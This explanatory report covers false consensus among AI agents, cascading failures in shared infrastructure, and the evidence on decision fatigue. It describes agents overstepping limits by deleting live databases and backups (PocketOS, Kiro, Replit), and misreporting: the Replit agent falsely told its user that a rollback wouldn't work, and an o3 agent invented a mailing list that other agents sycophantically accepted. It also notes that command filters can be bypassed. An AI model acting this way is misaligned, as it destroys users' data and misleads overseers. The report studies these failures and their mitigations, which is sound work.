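Agents can come to agree on something false in two ways. They may share a flaw because they run on the same model or on models with similar training, which is a common-cause failure. An agent may also give up a right answer because most of the others gave a different one.

Running the agents separately and then together, as in the test for emergent behaviour, shows whether they share a flaw or some deferred to others. If their wrong answers match when they run separately, they share a flaw. If the answers match only after the agents exchange messages, at least some of them deferred. Both can happen at once, for example if three agents in a group of five share a flaw and the other two defer to them.

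In slow drift, a shared file or convention gradually becomes inaccurate, and no agent has to persuade the others. Suppose the pump factory breaks five motors a week and nobody records the loss. After 20 weeks the stock table shows 100 motors too many, but the agents never chose between that number and the right one. A convention can drift too, as when the planning agent always allows two weeks for delivery while the supplier gets slower every month. A vote wouldn't reveal either problem, because all the voters would rely on the same table or convention.

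### What a vote is worth

Suppose three agents check whether an order is correct, and each is right 80% of the time. If their errors are independent, the majority is right whenever all three are right or exactly two are:

0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.512 + 0.384 = 0.896

If the three checkers always make the same errors, the majority is right 80% of the time, the same as a single checker. If they act as a single checker in half the cases and independently in the other half, the majority is right 84.8% of the time. This is the average of 80% and the 89.6% for fully independent checkers, so the overlap removes half the benefit of voting.

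Unanimous answers suffer more.

| Checkers' errors | Majority is right | All three are wrong | A unanimous answer is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 89.6% | 0.8% | 98.5% |
| Coincide in half the cases | 84.8% | 10.4% | 86.3% |
| Coincide fully | 80.0% | 20.0% | 80.0% |

A manager who accepts every unanimous answer and assumes the agents make errors independently expects about 1.5% of those answers to be wrong. If the agents' errors coincide in half the cases, almost 14% of the answers are wrong.

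Adding checkers doesn't solve this. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026) sets out the usual argument for voting, the Condorcet jury theorem, which says that a majority's accuracy approaches 100% as more voters are added. The theorem requires each voter to be right more than half the time and the errors to be independent. If checkers who are each right 80% of the time judge independently in half the cases and all give the same answer in the other half, even a thousand of them can't raise the majority's accuracy above 90%, because the shared answer is still right only 80% of the time.

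A standard formula converts N checkers into an equivalent number of independent ones:

effective number = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

Here ρ is the average correlation between two checkers' errors, which is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if they always coincide. The half-and-half case has a ρ of 0.5, so three checkers are equivalent to 1.5 independent ones, and adding more can never raise that above 2. The formula describes how much independent information the votes contain, but doesn't predict how often the majority will be right.

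### How often models make the same mistake

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest comparison, covering more than 350 models. On one leaderboard of 71 models, when two models both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they picked the same wrong option about 60% of the time, against 33% if they had picked at random. On a larger leaderboard of 349 models, where most questions had more options, they picked the same wrong option 42% of the time, against 13% at random. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when different companies had made them.

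Some of this agreement may be harmless. If the answer key is wrong, two models that are both right will appear to share an error. Models that have little else in common could also choose the same wrong option because it seems plausible, although a team that votes would still be misled.

Newer models show the same problem. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 pick the better response in each of 400 pairs. Each model was right 91–93% of the time. Their errors had a correlation of 0.56, which makes the three equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. Their majority vote was right 93.3% of the time, whereas a majority vote of three independent judges, each 92% accurate, would have been right 98.2% of the time.

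A majority vote can even do worse than one good model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority of 15 models answered 84.3% of questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5% correctly. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the right answer, but that answer was often outvoted. Sometimes no model answers correctly. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave 330 mathematics problems to 67 models from 21 providers, and all 67 failed on 17 of the problems.

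### Giving way to the group

Experiments on deference usually adapt Solomon Asch's 1950s psychology studies, in which people judged the length of lines after hearing several actors give the same wrong answer. In *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance–Receptivity Frontier*, Hussain and Nielbo (2026) tested 23 open-weight models, which anyone can download. Each model answered a question alone, then answered it again after reading wrong answers that the researchers attributed to other models. The table shows how often a model replaced a right answer with the group's wrong one.

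| What the model read | General knowledge | Hard science | Recall of facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| One wrong answer | 11.2% | 36.5% | 42.5% |
| A wrong majority and one right answer | 15.3% | 46.0% | 54.9% |
| Four identical wrong answers | 22.8% | 54.8% | 71.0% |

The first two columns come from multiple-choice tests, so some of the original right answers were lucky guesses, which wrong peers could easily overturn. To reduce this effect, Hussain and Nielbo looked only at right answers that a model had kept when one peer was wrong. When four peers were wrong, models still abandoned 14.7% of these answers on general knowledge and 34.4% on science.

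Individual models ranged from 1.8% to 83.7% on general knowledge, and larger models were no more resistant than smaller ones. Compared with peers that simply stated an answer, peers that sounded certain were less persuasive, and those that added a one-line reason were slightly more persuasive. The models had to answer immediately in these trials, and none was a leading commercial model.

Rajasekaran and Vasileiou (2026), in *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models*, tested six leading models, including GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon. Each model filled the blank in a sentence 100 times to show which words it tended to use. It then chose between the word it had used most and an alternative, first alone and then after reading that up to ten other participants had all picked the word it chose less often.

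If the rival was a word the model sometimes used, one participant raised the rival's share by 22 percentage points on average, and ten raised it by 49. If the model had never used the word but it was close in meaning to the favourite, ten participants raised its share by 30 points. For words with a quite different meaning, the average shift was zero.

More than one word can fit a blank, so a model that switched hadn't necessarily made a mistake. The result still suggests that current models follow a majority when its answer is plausible and ignore it when it isn't. Rajasekaran and Vasileiou think a series of small, plausible steps could therefore lead a model far from its own answer, but they didn't test this.

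### The list of 93 people

In 2025, four agents in the AI Village set out to write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person. AI Digest's *Season 2 Recap* reports that when they began inviting guests, an agent built on OpenAI's o3 invented a mailing list of 93 people and told another agent, Claude Sonnet 3.7, to look it up. Sonnet took this as an instruction to create a file and made an empty one called "RESONANCE-Mailing-List-Export-93", after the story's title.

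All four agents then spent four days trying to recover the list, or about eight hours in total, since the Village ran for two hours a day at the time. Several people told them repeatedly that the list had never existed, but they kept searching. Claude Opus 4 eventually tried to rebuild it from its own mailbox, and produced a list of the agents themselves and the project's helpdesk. The agents accepted only then that there had never been a list. The event went ahead on 18 June with 23 guests.

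The case fits deference better than a shared flaw, since o3 invented the list alone and nothing suggests that the others would have come up with the same 93 people. But the others first took a single agent's claim at face value, and only then was there a majority to follow. They probably had no earlier view about a mailing list to give up, which would have made the claim easier to accept than a wrong answer in an experiment.

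A weakness shared by agents running on models from more than one company helped the claim spread. AI Digest observed that the other agents tended to believe what they read and to save such "facts" in their memories. Those memories and the empty file then made the belief persist. The belief began with one invented claim rather than developing through slow drift. Gemini 2.5 Pro's behaviour in the Village was closer to drift, because it kept recording its own misclicks as software faults until it expected the next one to be a fault as well.

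Tekofsky, in *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?*, attributes the spread of the list to "sycophantic agreement". Nobody reran the episode without o3 to check this explanation, and she describes the Village as proof that such things can happen, not as a controlled experiment. She also reports that by the end of 2025, OpenAI's newer GPT-5.2 had not invented resources as o3 had.

### Preventing and detecting false consensus

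Designers often mix models from different companies so that the agents won't share the same flaws. Mixing doesn't stop agents from deferring to each other, though. The Village used models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and the false list still reached every agent because it spread through messages.

Choosing models from different companies is not a reliable way to avoid shared flaws. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) found that the errors of a Gemma model and a large Qwen model, which come from different developers, were more alike than those of two Qwen models of different sizes. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a review of experiments on writing software, cites one in which combining models improved reliability by less than half as much as it would have if their errors had been independent.

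A safer approach is to test candidate models on questions with known answers and choose accurate ones that fail on different questions. This can reduce the group's accuracy. Hossain and colleagues added five weaker models to six strong ones, which raised the effective number of judges from 1.9 to 3.8. A majority vote of all eleven was right 91.5% of the time, slightly less often than a majority vote of just GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5.

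A more direct way to deal with deference is to have each agent commit to an answer before it sees any others, and have software count those blind answers. This doesn't fix flaws the agents share, and it prevents useful corrections. When Hussain and Nielbo showed models four right answers to general-knowledge questions they had missed, the models switched to the right answer about 60% of the time. An operator could get some of the benefits of both blind answers and discussion by recording the blind answers, letting the agents discuss them, and asking a person to review any case in which the discussion reversed the majority. Without that record, the disagreement may be invisible. *Silent Dissent* (2026) reports that agents that yield to a majority can still represent their original premise internally, where other agents can't read it.

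Telling agents to stand firm is a poor remedy because it can also make them reject corrections. With the strongest published method that Hussain and Nielbo tested, the share of right answers that models kept rose by 7.9 percentage points, but the share of corrections they accepted fell by 15.3 points. Asking models to reason before answering improved both figures in subjects such as mathematics, where they could work out the answer themselves, but made no clear difference on questions that depend on memory.

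A blind vote also covers only the questions someone thinks to ask. o3 mentioned the mailing list in an instruction, as if everyone knew about it, so there was no obvious moment to vote on whether it existed. A label showing where each claim came from would have been more useful, because it would have shown that four agents' belief came from one message with no supporting document.

A label on an agent's claim should point to the evidence and not just name the speaker. Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026), in *LLMs Trust Their Own*, showed 12 open-weight models the same wrong answer from seven peers. The models adopted it 13.3% of the time when the peers had no label, 16.7% when a label put the peers in the model's own group, and 7.6% when it put them in another group. The labels changed the results even when the groups were just called "Blue" and "Green". Reasoning before answering removed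 most of the effect.

Checking against outside facts can expose a false agreement, whether it came from a flaw the agents share, from agents deferring to one another, or from a shared file that has gradually become inaccurate. For example, counting the motors in the storeroom would reveal an error in the stock table, however many agents relied on it. Hussain and Nielbo expect that looking up facts would help agents reject their peers' wrong answers without also rejecting right ones, but they haven't tested this.

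The Village agents searched for their list for four days, and finding nothing didn't change their minds. A check needs a rule for when to give up, such as deleting the claim from every agent's memory if the agent that first mentioned the list can't produce it within ten minutes. The check must also use a source that the agents can't write to, because a search for the list by name would have found Sonnet's empty file.

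## Failures that spread through tools and shared services

A failure can spread through shared state instead of messages, even when no agent passes on a false statement. For example, an agent might delete a file, change a price or send a thousand requests, and other programs then respond as their programmers intended.

### How a fault can spread

Data is stale if it was correct when a program read it but has since changed. Suppose the pump company also sells spare motors, and two sales agents read at 8:00 that the storeroom has 300. One promises 200 to a repair shop, and a minute later the other promises 200 to a different shop. Each promise was within the stock that the agent saw, but together they total 400. Programmers call this a race condition, because the result depends on the order in which the programs act.

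Automatic retries can overload a service. Software often repeats a failed request, which helps if the fault is brief but adds load if the service is already overloaded. Retries also multiply when several layers of software make them. If an agent tries a tool three times, the tool tries a database three times for each attempt, and the database's connection software does the same, one request becomes 27 attempts (3 × 3 × 3). Agents can also overload a service by using it heavily, as happened to OpenAI's package store in July 2026.

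A retry may repeat an action that already worked. Eurasia Review's *The Cloud Is Back, Who Lets The AI Act Again?* warns about agents that blindly retry unfinished purchases after an outage. If an agent orders 1,000 motors and loses its connection before the confirmation arrives, a second attempt could bring the total to 2,000. Giving each order a unique number would let the supplier's software recognise the repeat.

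An agent's credentials often permit more than its task requires. The planning agent only needs to read the sales forecast, but if its login also lets it delete files, one badly formed command could remove data that other agents use.

Automated repair and maintenance can make things worse when their rules don't fit the situation. In February 2026, a clean-up job at the network company Cloudflare was supposed to remove unused blocks of internet addresses. Instead, the job treated an empty value as an instruction to remove every block (Haranas, 2026, *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026*). It withdrew about 1,100 blocks, roughly a quarter of those in the affected service, before engineers reversed the change. The outage lasted six hours.

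A backup gives little protection if an agent that can delete the original files can also delete the backup. In a since-deleted Reddit post, a developer claimed that Claude Code had wiped 48,218 files from a live project in 103 seconds. According to TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds*, the agent's clean-up script also damaged the folder that held the project's version history, so the developer couldn't use it to recover the files.

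### Perrow's two conditions

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow identified two conditions that make serious accidents likely in some technologies despite elaborate safety equipment.

Complex interaction means parts affect one another in ways that designers didn't plan and operators can't easily see. On an assembly line, by contrast, it is obvious which stations a stoppage will affect and in what order. Tight coupling means there is little slack between parts, so a problem in one quickly affects the next and operators have little time to intervene. Perrow considered nuclear power plants both complex and tightly coupled, universities complex but loosely coupled, and dams tightly coupled but fairly simple.

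He argued that small faults in a system that meets both conditions will sooner or later combine into a "system accident" that no single faulty part explains. He called these accidents normal, even if they are rare, because they follow from the system's design. Extra safety devices may not prevent them, since every device adds interactions.

Perrow placed technologies on his chart by judgement and had no scale for complexity or coupling, so his theory can't predict how often an agent system will fail. It is more useful for comparing designs. Agents probably make interactions more complex, because they choose their own steps, and they tighten coupling if they act before anyone can intervene. The pump company could loosen the coupling by holding every order overnight, which would give the manager time to catch mistakes but delay every delivery by a day.

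### The AWS outage of October 2025

Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents computing power and software to other companies, had a long outage in its Northern Virginia region on 19 and 20 October 2025. The outage involved a conflict between conventional automated programs, and no language-model agent is reported to have caused it. But AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* explains in unusual detail how the failure spread.

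Before a program connects to an online service, it looks up the service's name in DNS, the internet's address book. AWS automatically updates the DNS records for DynamoDB, a database that many of its other services need. One program, the DNS Planner, writes plans that list which machines should receive traffic. Three copies of another program, the DNS Enactor, apply these plans. The copies run independently in separate locations so updates continue if one fails.

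Two of the Enactors collided as follows.

1. The first Enactor checked that its plan was newer than the one in use and began applying it, but ran into unusually long delays.
2. Meanwhile, the Planner produced many newer plans, and the second Enactor quickly applied the latest one to every address.
3. The second Enactor then started a clean-up to delete plans much older than its own.
4. At the same time, the first Enactor reached DynamoDB's main address for the region and replaced the new plan with its old one. Its check was stale by then, so it didn't prevent this.
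5. The clean-up deleted the old plan, although it was now in use, and left the address record empty.

From 11:48 pm Pacific time, programs that looked up this address could no longer make new connections to DynamoDB. The deletion also prevented every Enactor from applying another plan, so engineers had to step in. They identified the problem within 50 minutes and restored the records by 2:25 am.

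Both Enactors had followed their rules. The first kept retrying until it could apply its plan, and the second deleted a plan that was obsolete. The timing of these actions left the record empty, a clear example of complex interaction.

The wider disruption continued for almost 12 more hours, partly because of the recovery. AWS's EC2 service rents out virtual computers that run on physical servers. Its management software has to check each server every few minutes to keep a "lease" on it, and these checks depend on DynamoDB. As leases gradually expired during the DynamoDB outage, EC2 couldn't start new virtual computers on the affected servers.

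When DynamoDB recovered, the software tried to renew the server leases across the whole region. There were so many that the attempts timed out, which added more attempts to the queue. AWS calls this state "congestive collapse" and had no established procedure for recovering from it. At 4:14 am engineers began limiting incoming requests and restarting parts of the management software to clear the queues. By 5:28 am every server had a lease again.

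Another program then had a backlog of network settings to send out, delayed by hours, so customers could start virtual computers that had no proper network connection. The system that checks the health of AWS's load balancers, which distribute traffic among machines, began using new computers before their settings had arrived. Some healthy machines alternately failed and passed their checks, so the software kept removing them and putting them back. This added to the load on the checking system and triggered an automatic response that took more capacity out of service. Engineers recovered the capacity at 9:36 am by switching that response off.

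Looser coupling protected some customers. Virtual machines that were already running kept working, and customers with copies of their tables in other regions could use those copies, although they became out of date.

AWS's support site locked out legitimate customers when a system for account information sent it invalid responses. The site had a fallback that bypassed this system, but only if the system failed to respond.

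### Microsoft's rerouted traffic

In November 2026, automated repair spread a failure through Microsoft 365, an email and office service. Business Standard's *Over 80% of servers were down at peak of global outage* reports Microsoft executive Charles Lamanna's explanation that a change the company began rolling out in July contained a defect. Under certain loads, the defect could make the gateway servers in front of many Microsoft 365 services stop responding.

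The change caused no trouble for more than three months, until three conditions coincided. Microsoft Teams had moved its traffic to the same gateway about 15 hours earlier, nearly 14% of the gateway's capacity was out of service, and US traffic was at its peak. In its incident report, Microsoft (2026) says this combination would not have caused a disruption without the defect. The report attributes the missing capacity to planned maintenance, whereas Lamanna had blamed an unrelated issue from the day before.

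When a server stopped responding, traffic software sent its users to the others. If total traffic stays the same, losing 14% of the servers gives each remaining one about 16% more work (1 ÷ 0.86 ≈ 1.16), and losing 80% multiplies the work by five. Within two hours, more than 80% of the servers were unresponsive. Servers that came back online failed again under the waiting traffic, much as AWS's lease renewals had. Microsoft said no AI agent was involved.

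### Did the agents' mistakes spread?

The reported cases of agents damaging live systems look more like single mistakes with large consequences than like the AWS cascade. One of the best documented happened in April 2026 at PocketOS, a startup that makes software for car rental businesses. According to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*, the coding tool Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, sent a single request to Railway, the startup's hosting company, that deleted the live database and the backups stored with it.

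Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, gives Railway's explanation of how an AI agent deleted a storage volume. The agent was trying to fix an unrelated problem and decided that deleting the volume was a reasonable step. On the user's machine, it found an access token, a kind of password for programs, that gave access to everything in the user's account. Railway ran the deletion immediately, although a user who deleted the volume through its website would have had 48 hours to undo it.

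PocketOS's founder, Jeremy Crane, blamed the surrounding systems more than the model. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* reports his objections that one request could erase a volume without confirmation and that the backups were on the same volume as the live data. The outage lasted 30 hours. Tom's Hardware reports that Railway restored the data, apparently in full. Railway also had off-site copies for disasters.

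Customers had little reason to expect such a rescue. Another customer had lost a volume on 13 April and asked for help in a forum thread, *Postgress volume lost*. A Railway employee replied that deletions requested by a program, unlike those made on the website, were immediate and permanent.

The PocketOS deletion was mainly one large mistake, in which a single action removed both the data and the backups. The failure then spread to PocketOS's customers. Crane says in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that they used the software for reservations and payments, and that some couldn't operate without it.

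The evidence is weaker for an AWS interruption in December 2025. According to a Financial Times story relayed by The Standard, engineers let Amazon's coding agent Kiro change a system that customers used, and it decided to "delete and recreate the environment", causing a 13-hour interruption. Amazon replied that the interruption affected only Cost Explorer, a tool for tracking cloud spending, in one of 39 regions, and that no customers had enquired about it. The company blamed user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls". In a statement quoted by The Stack, it said an engineer was using a role with broader permissions than expected.

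The two accounts are more compatible than they first appear, because the broad role would explain how Kiro could delete the environment and the agent's decision would explain why it did. Amazon argues that any developer tool, or a person working by hand, could have had the same access problem. That is true of the permissions, but it doesn't show that an engineer would have chosen to delete the environment. Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for access to live systems. Neither account describes the fault spreading to other services, so it appears to have been a single mistake. The Financial Times also reported a second AWS outage, which Amazon denies.

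In March 2026, Amazon held a meeting about several outages in its retail business. Fortune (2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that the company described a "trend of incidents" with a "high blast radius", related to AI-assisted changes and other factors. "Blast radius" means how much damage a fault can do, so the phrase could describe either a cascade or one large mistake.

The Replit case of July 2025 also fits the pattern of a single mistake. Jason Lemkin, a software investor, reported that Replit's coding agent had deleted his project's live database during a freeze on changes and told him that a rollback wouldn't work. He tried one anyway and recovered the data, which he might have lost for good if he had believed the agent.

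*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analyses 290 public reports of agents misusing files. Of these, 158 were incidents with confirmed harm, and the rest were demonstrated attacks or weaknesses. Among the incidents and attacks, 42% involved harm outside the project the agent was working on. Where the reports described the agent's reaction, 68% of agents carried on as if nothing had gone wrong. Where the outcome for the data was known, the data was unrecoverable in 40% of cases. People are more likely to report serious or striking failures, so these percentages don't show how often agents cause harm. The published categories also don't separate failures that spread from large single mistakes.

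Agents could become more like the automation in the AWS outage if companies let them repair live systems. The software developer Boris Tane has proposed that agents answer alerts first and call a person only when they can't fix the problem. Hochstein (2026), in *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*, compares this to building control-system automation out of agents, which he considers the most complex software people have ever made. In Perrow's terms, such agents could add complex interaction to systems that are already tightly coupled. Hochstein's warning about future incidents is a prediction, and none of the agent incidents above tests it.

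### Limiting the damage, and what it costs

Reid and colleagues stress that who can apply a control depends on who runs the system. PocketOS could have used a token with narrower permissions, but only Railway could change how its service handled deletions.

A token limited to PocketOS's test environment would have prevented the deletion. Railway offered tokens that narrow, but Abdelwahab admits that the easiest way to create a token gave it more access than the work required. Narrow permissions take time to set up because someone has to determine what each task needs, and the agent gets stuck whenever they leave something out. Zhong and colleagues found that sandboxes, which confine an agent to certain files, sometimes blocked legitimate tests and builds. Repeated offers to rerun a command outside the sandbox then pushed users to switch the sandbox off. Blocking particular commands is even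 less reliable. For example, if a filter forbids the usual command for deleting a file, an agent can delete the file with a line of Python.

Rate limits restrict how often a program may act. They helped AWS clear its queues, but customers kept getting "request limit exceeded" errors after the servers had recovered. AWS now plans to adjust some limits according to the length of the queue. A rate limit wouldn't have helped PocketOS, which lost its database through one request. Limiting the size of a change can stop some mistakes of that kind. If Cloudflare's job had been limited to withdrawing 1% of the addresses in a run, it would have stopped after about 44 blocks instead of 1,100. AWS is adding a similar limit on how much capacity one load balancer can remove. With limits like these, somebody has to authorise every legitimate large change.

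A circuit breaker stops requests to a service that keeps failing. After five failures in a row, for example, the ordering agent's harness could block all requests to a supplier's website for ten minutes, then let one through as a test. If the test succeeds, normal traffic resumes. The pause gives the website time to recover, but it will also block some requests that would have worked. A breaker can also react to the wrong signal and cut off a healthy service, much as AWS's health checks removed healthy machines. If it counts only missing replies, it won't detect a service that responds with invalid data, as happened at AWS's support site.

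Staging lets people inspect a change before it takes full effect. Zhong and colleagues built a file system that holds an agent's changes until the user accepts them and lets the agent see and undo the effects of each command. In 11 tasks with hidden destructive side effects, agents noticed and reversed the damage in eight. In the other three, the changes looked to the agent like part of the task, but the user could still reject them. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded 99% of the time, the same as without the system, and interrupted the user less often. The method protects only files, so it wouldn't have held back the request to Railway. The user also has to do a final review before the work takes effect.

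Software companies also release changes to a few machines first. This catches only faults that appear under the conditions of the early release. Microsoft's defect stayed hidden for months after the worldwide release. Load tests had missed it because they focused on weaker hardware, and the defect was worse on newer machines with more processor cores.

Separate backups need to be protected by credentials that the agent doesn't have. Railway's *Backups* still lists among its limitations that "wiping a volume deletes all backups", so customers who want a copy that survives this need to keep one elsewhere. They have to pay for the extra storage and test that they can restore the copy. If they do have to restore it, they will lose any changes made since the last backup, which could be almost a day's work with daily backups.

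Rollback returns a system to an earlier state. Railway now delays deletions requested by programs for 48 hours too, so users can undo them. The delay uses storage and keeps data that someone may have good reason to erase at once. Undoing an old change can be slow. Microsoft's usual methods couldn't quickly reverse one from July, so its engineers had to write an update that restored the earlier code, then take groups of servers out of service to install it. Some effects can't be reversed at all. Changing a leaked password makes the old one useless, but doesn't recover anything an intruder has already copied.

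When a service is restored, its users also have to find out which of their unfinished transactions went through. After the Microsoft outage, the city council in Hamilton, New Zealand, kept its online counters closed over the weekend and reopened them one by one after checks. Residents could still pay in person but had to wait to pay online.

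## What decision fatigue is and how good the evidence is

Staged changes, limits on large orders and peer review all leave a decision to a person. Decision fatigue is a claimed decline in the effort or quality of people's decisions after they have made many. *Systematic review of the effects of decision fatigue in healthcare professionals* (Maier, Powell and colleagues, 2025) defines it as a tendency to make less effortful decisions as the mental burden of deciding builds up.

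Decision fatigue is defined partly by its cause, so a worse decision late in the day isn't enough to show it. Suppose the purchasing manager at the pump company queries 10% of orders in the morning and 2% in the afternoon. Making decisions may have worn her out, but she could also be bored, hungry or short of time. The orders may differ too, if the agents deal with new suppliers first and routine restocking later.

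A good test would have two groups of managers review the same orders at the same hour. Before that, one group would approve or reject sixty other orders, while the other spent as long on equally dull work without decisions, such as copying part numbers. If the first group then let more bad orders through, the earlier decisions would be the likely cause. The researchers would also have to state their prediction in advance, because almost any change can look like fatigue afterwards. For example, they could attribute quick approvals to managers no longer reading the orders, or slow approvals to managers losing concentration.

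### A limited store of self-control

The idea of decision fatigue comes from ego depletion, the theory that self-control draws on a limited store and that using it leaves less for the next task. In *The Triumph of Ego Depletion*, Baumeister recalls reading in the 1980s that navy personnel couldn't keep their attention on sonar screens indefinitely, even though missing a submarine could kill them. In a well-known 1998 experiment, he and his colleagues seated hungry students in front of fresh chocolate biscuits and a bowl of radishes. Students who could eat only the radishes later gave up on an unsolvable puzzle after about 8 minutes, compared with about 19 for those who could eat the biscuits.

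Researchers extended the theory to decisions by claiming that choosing uses the same store. In 2008, Kathleen Vohs and colleagues reported that people who had made many choices between products then kept a hand in ice water for less time than people who had considered products without choosing.

Most experiments on ego depletion follow the same plan. One group does a task that demands self-control, another does an easier version, and then both do a second demanding task. Researchers measure the effect as d, the difference between the groups' average scores divided by the usual spread of individual scores. In an analysis of 83 such studies, d was 0.62, which means the average person in the depleted group did worse than about 73% of the other group, compared with 50% if there were no effect.

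That average may be largely a result of which studies journals chose to publish. According to *Understanding Performance Decrements in a Letter-Canceling Task*, a reanalysis that corrected for publication bias found no meaningful difference from zero. Another analysis, which included unpublished work, found a reliable effect only on standardised test scores. Baumeister objects that if the published positive results were due to chance, there would be as many results in the opposite direction, and there are almost none. But journals that prefer the expected result would reject opposite results, and many researchers would never submit them.

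### Failed replications and the defenders' reply

*A multilab preregistered replication of the ego-depletion effect* (Hagger, Chatzisarantis et al., 2016) reports one experiment that 23 laboratories ran with a total of 2,141 people. In the hard version of the first task, done on a computer, people had to spot words containing an "e", but only if the "e" wasn't close to another vowel. In the second task they saw three digits and had to report the odd one out, which is harder when the digit doesn't match its position, as in 112, than when it does, as in 121 (Medical Xpress, 2016). The hard version's effect on performance in the second task was d = 0.04, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.07 to 0.15.

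Baumeister and Vohs (2016), in *Misguided Effort with Elusive Implications*, replied that the first task hadn't depleted anyone. In the original version, people crossed out every "e" on a printed page until it became a habit, then had to resist the habit when the rules changed. The replication skipped the habit-forming stage, so in their view there was no impulse to resist. Participants found the task frustrating but not tiring. Baumeister and Vohs also said they had approved the method under pressure, after the organisers turned down the procedures Baumeister suggested.

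Hagger and Chatzisarantis (2016), in a commentary on *Misguided Effort with Elusive Implications*, replied that people working under time pressure do have to stop themselves from responding to every "e". They added that all but one of the laboratories had expected a real effect, so sceptics hadn't rigged the test. Three laboratories found an effect, one of them in the opposite direction to the one predicted.

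Baumeister and Vohs also pointed to a reanalysis by Junhua Dang, in which people in the depletion group who felt more tired did worse on the second task. This is weak support, because the experiment didn't assign people to feel tired. People who find one task exhausting may be worse at the next one anyway.

Baumeister and Vohs accepted that the burden of proof had shifted to them and promised a new test with established procedures. *A Multisite Preregistered Paradigmatic Test of the Ego-Depletion Effect* (Vohs, Schmeichel and colleagues, 2021) reports a test of 3,531 people in 36 laboratories. Specialists in ego depletion proposed the tasks. Some laboratories used the printed "e" task with the habit restored, followed by mostly unsolvable puzzles. In the others, people wrote a story without the letters "a" and "n", then answered questions such as how many seeds a watermelon has.

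The effect was d = 0.06 and not statistically significant. The results were 4.4 times as likely if there was no effect as they were if the effect was around 0.30, as the researchers had predicted. This is evidence against an effect of that size, but a very small effect is still possible.

Vohs and colleagues excluded 30% of the participants under rules set beforehand, for reasons such as making too many errors or using a phone. With everyone included, the effect was d = 0.08, which was just statistically significant. Baumeister complains that the journal's editor had this second result put in an online supplement, although the paper's abstract reports it. The harder first tasks also left people only slightly more tired, at 3.3 against 2.9 on a seven-point scale. Defenders of the theory can say that the tasks hardly used up people's self-control, but these tasks come from the literature that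 first supported the theory. If they don't deplete people, the earlier successes with them need another explanation. Englert and Bertrams (2021), in *Again, No Evidence for or Against the Existence of Ego Depletion*, think the new test doesn't settle whether the effect exists.

A third large test, *A Multilab Replication of the Ego Depletion Effect* (2021), did find a significant effect. People first named the ink colour of words that spelled other colours, then had to look away from a flash on a screen.

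| Test | Laboratories | People | d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hagger, Chatzisarantis and colleagues, 2016 | 23 | 2,141 | 0.04 |
| *A Multilab Replication of the Ego Depletion Effect*, 2021 | 12 | 1,775 | 0.10 |
| Vohs and colleagues, 2021 | 36 | 3,531 | 0.06 |

At d = 0.10, the average depleted person does worse than 54% of the other group. Baumeister reports that a fourth test, published by Dang and others in 2025, found a much larger effect, though he gives no figure. A reader comment below Baumeister's essay quotes the psychologist Michael Inzlicht, who attributes the larger effect to a first task more like the ones researchers use to tire people. If he is right, the new result is at least as much evidence for ordinary mental fatigue as for a store of willpower.

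These experiments weaken the theory behind decision fatigue, but they are all short, and none measures how well professionals such as judges or nurses make decisions after a morning's work.

### The parole judges

In the best-known field study, published in 2011, Shai Danziger and colleagues analysed 1,112 rulings by Israeli parole judges. The share of rulings in the prisoner's favour fell from about 65% at the start of each session to nearly zero at the end, then returned to about 65% after a food break. Danziger and colleagues suggested that tired judges defaulted to refusing parole because it keeps things as they are.

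Keren Weinshall-Margel and John Shapard replied the same year that the cases weren't heard in random order. The boards tried to finish all the cases from one prison before a break, and prisoners without a lawyer, who won parole much less often, usually came last. Danziger and colleagues answered that the pattern remained after they accounted for lawyers.

In 2016, Andreas Glöckner raised a different objection, that judges may plan around their breaks. Favourable rulings took about seven minutes on average and refusals about five. If a judge has six minutes left before lunch and starts only a case that looks short, the last case of the session will nearly always be a refusal. The prisoner would have got the same ruling at nine in the morning. Glöckner's simulations showed that such planning could produce much of the drop in favourable rulings.

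Andersson, Lindberg and colleagues (2025), in *No evidence for decision fatigue using large-scale field data from healthcare*, describe the debate as mainly about the size of the effect, which critics argue the original study overestimated. They mention an unpublished follow-up that found a weaker effect, and later studies of judges with mixed results. It is hard to believe that tiredness alone caused a fall from 65% to almost nothing, but the objections don't rule out a smaller effect.

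### Doctors and analysts

Research on decision fatigue has since moved largely to medicine. *Decision fatigue among military primary care physicians* cites studies in which doctors prescribed more antibiotics as a shift went on, and more opioids for back pain by the end of the day. In a Swedish orthopaedic clinic, surgeons scheduled an operation for about 40% of the patients they saw first in a half-day shift, but only about 20% of those they saw last. Outside medicine, *An integrative review on unveiling the causes and effects of decision fatigue* includes a study of 605,835 earnings forecasts, which were less accurate when the analyst had already issued many that day.

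Researchers took more prescriptions as a sign of fatigue in some of these studies and fewer operations as a sign of it in another. Both interpretations make sense, since a prescription can end a conversation quickly and not operating is the cautious choice. But Andersson and colleagues point out that researchers can usually find such an interpretation once they have seen the data. Few of them committed to a prediction beforehand.

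Maier and colleagues reviewed 82 studies and papers on decision fatigue in healthcare, 72 of them quantitative, and found significant effects in 45% of the quantitative tests. That is far more than chance would produce if every test were sound, but this count gives confounded studies the same weight as careful ones. Maier and colleagues also found that researchers defined decision fatigue inconsistently and measured it poorly.

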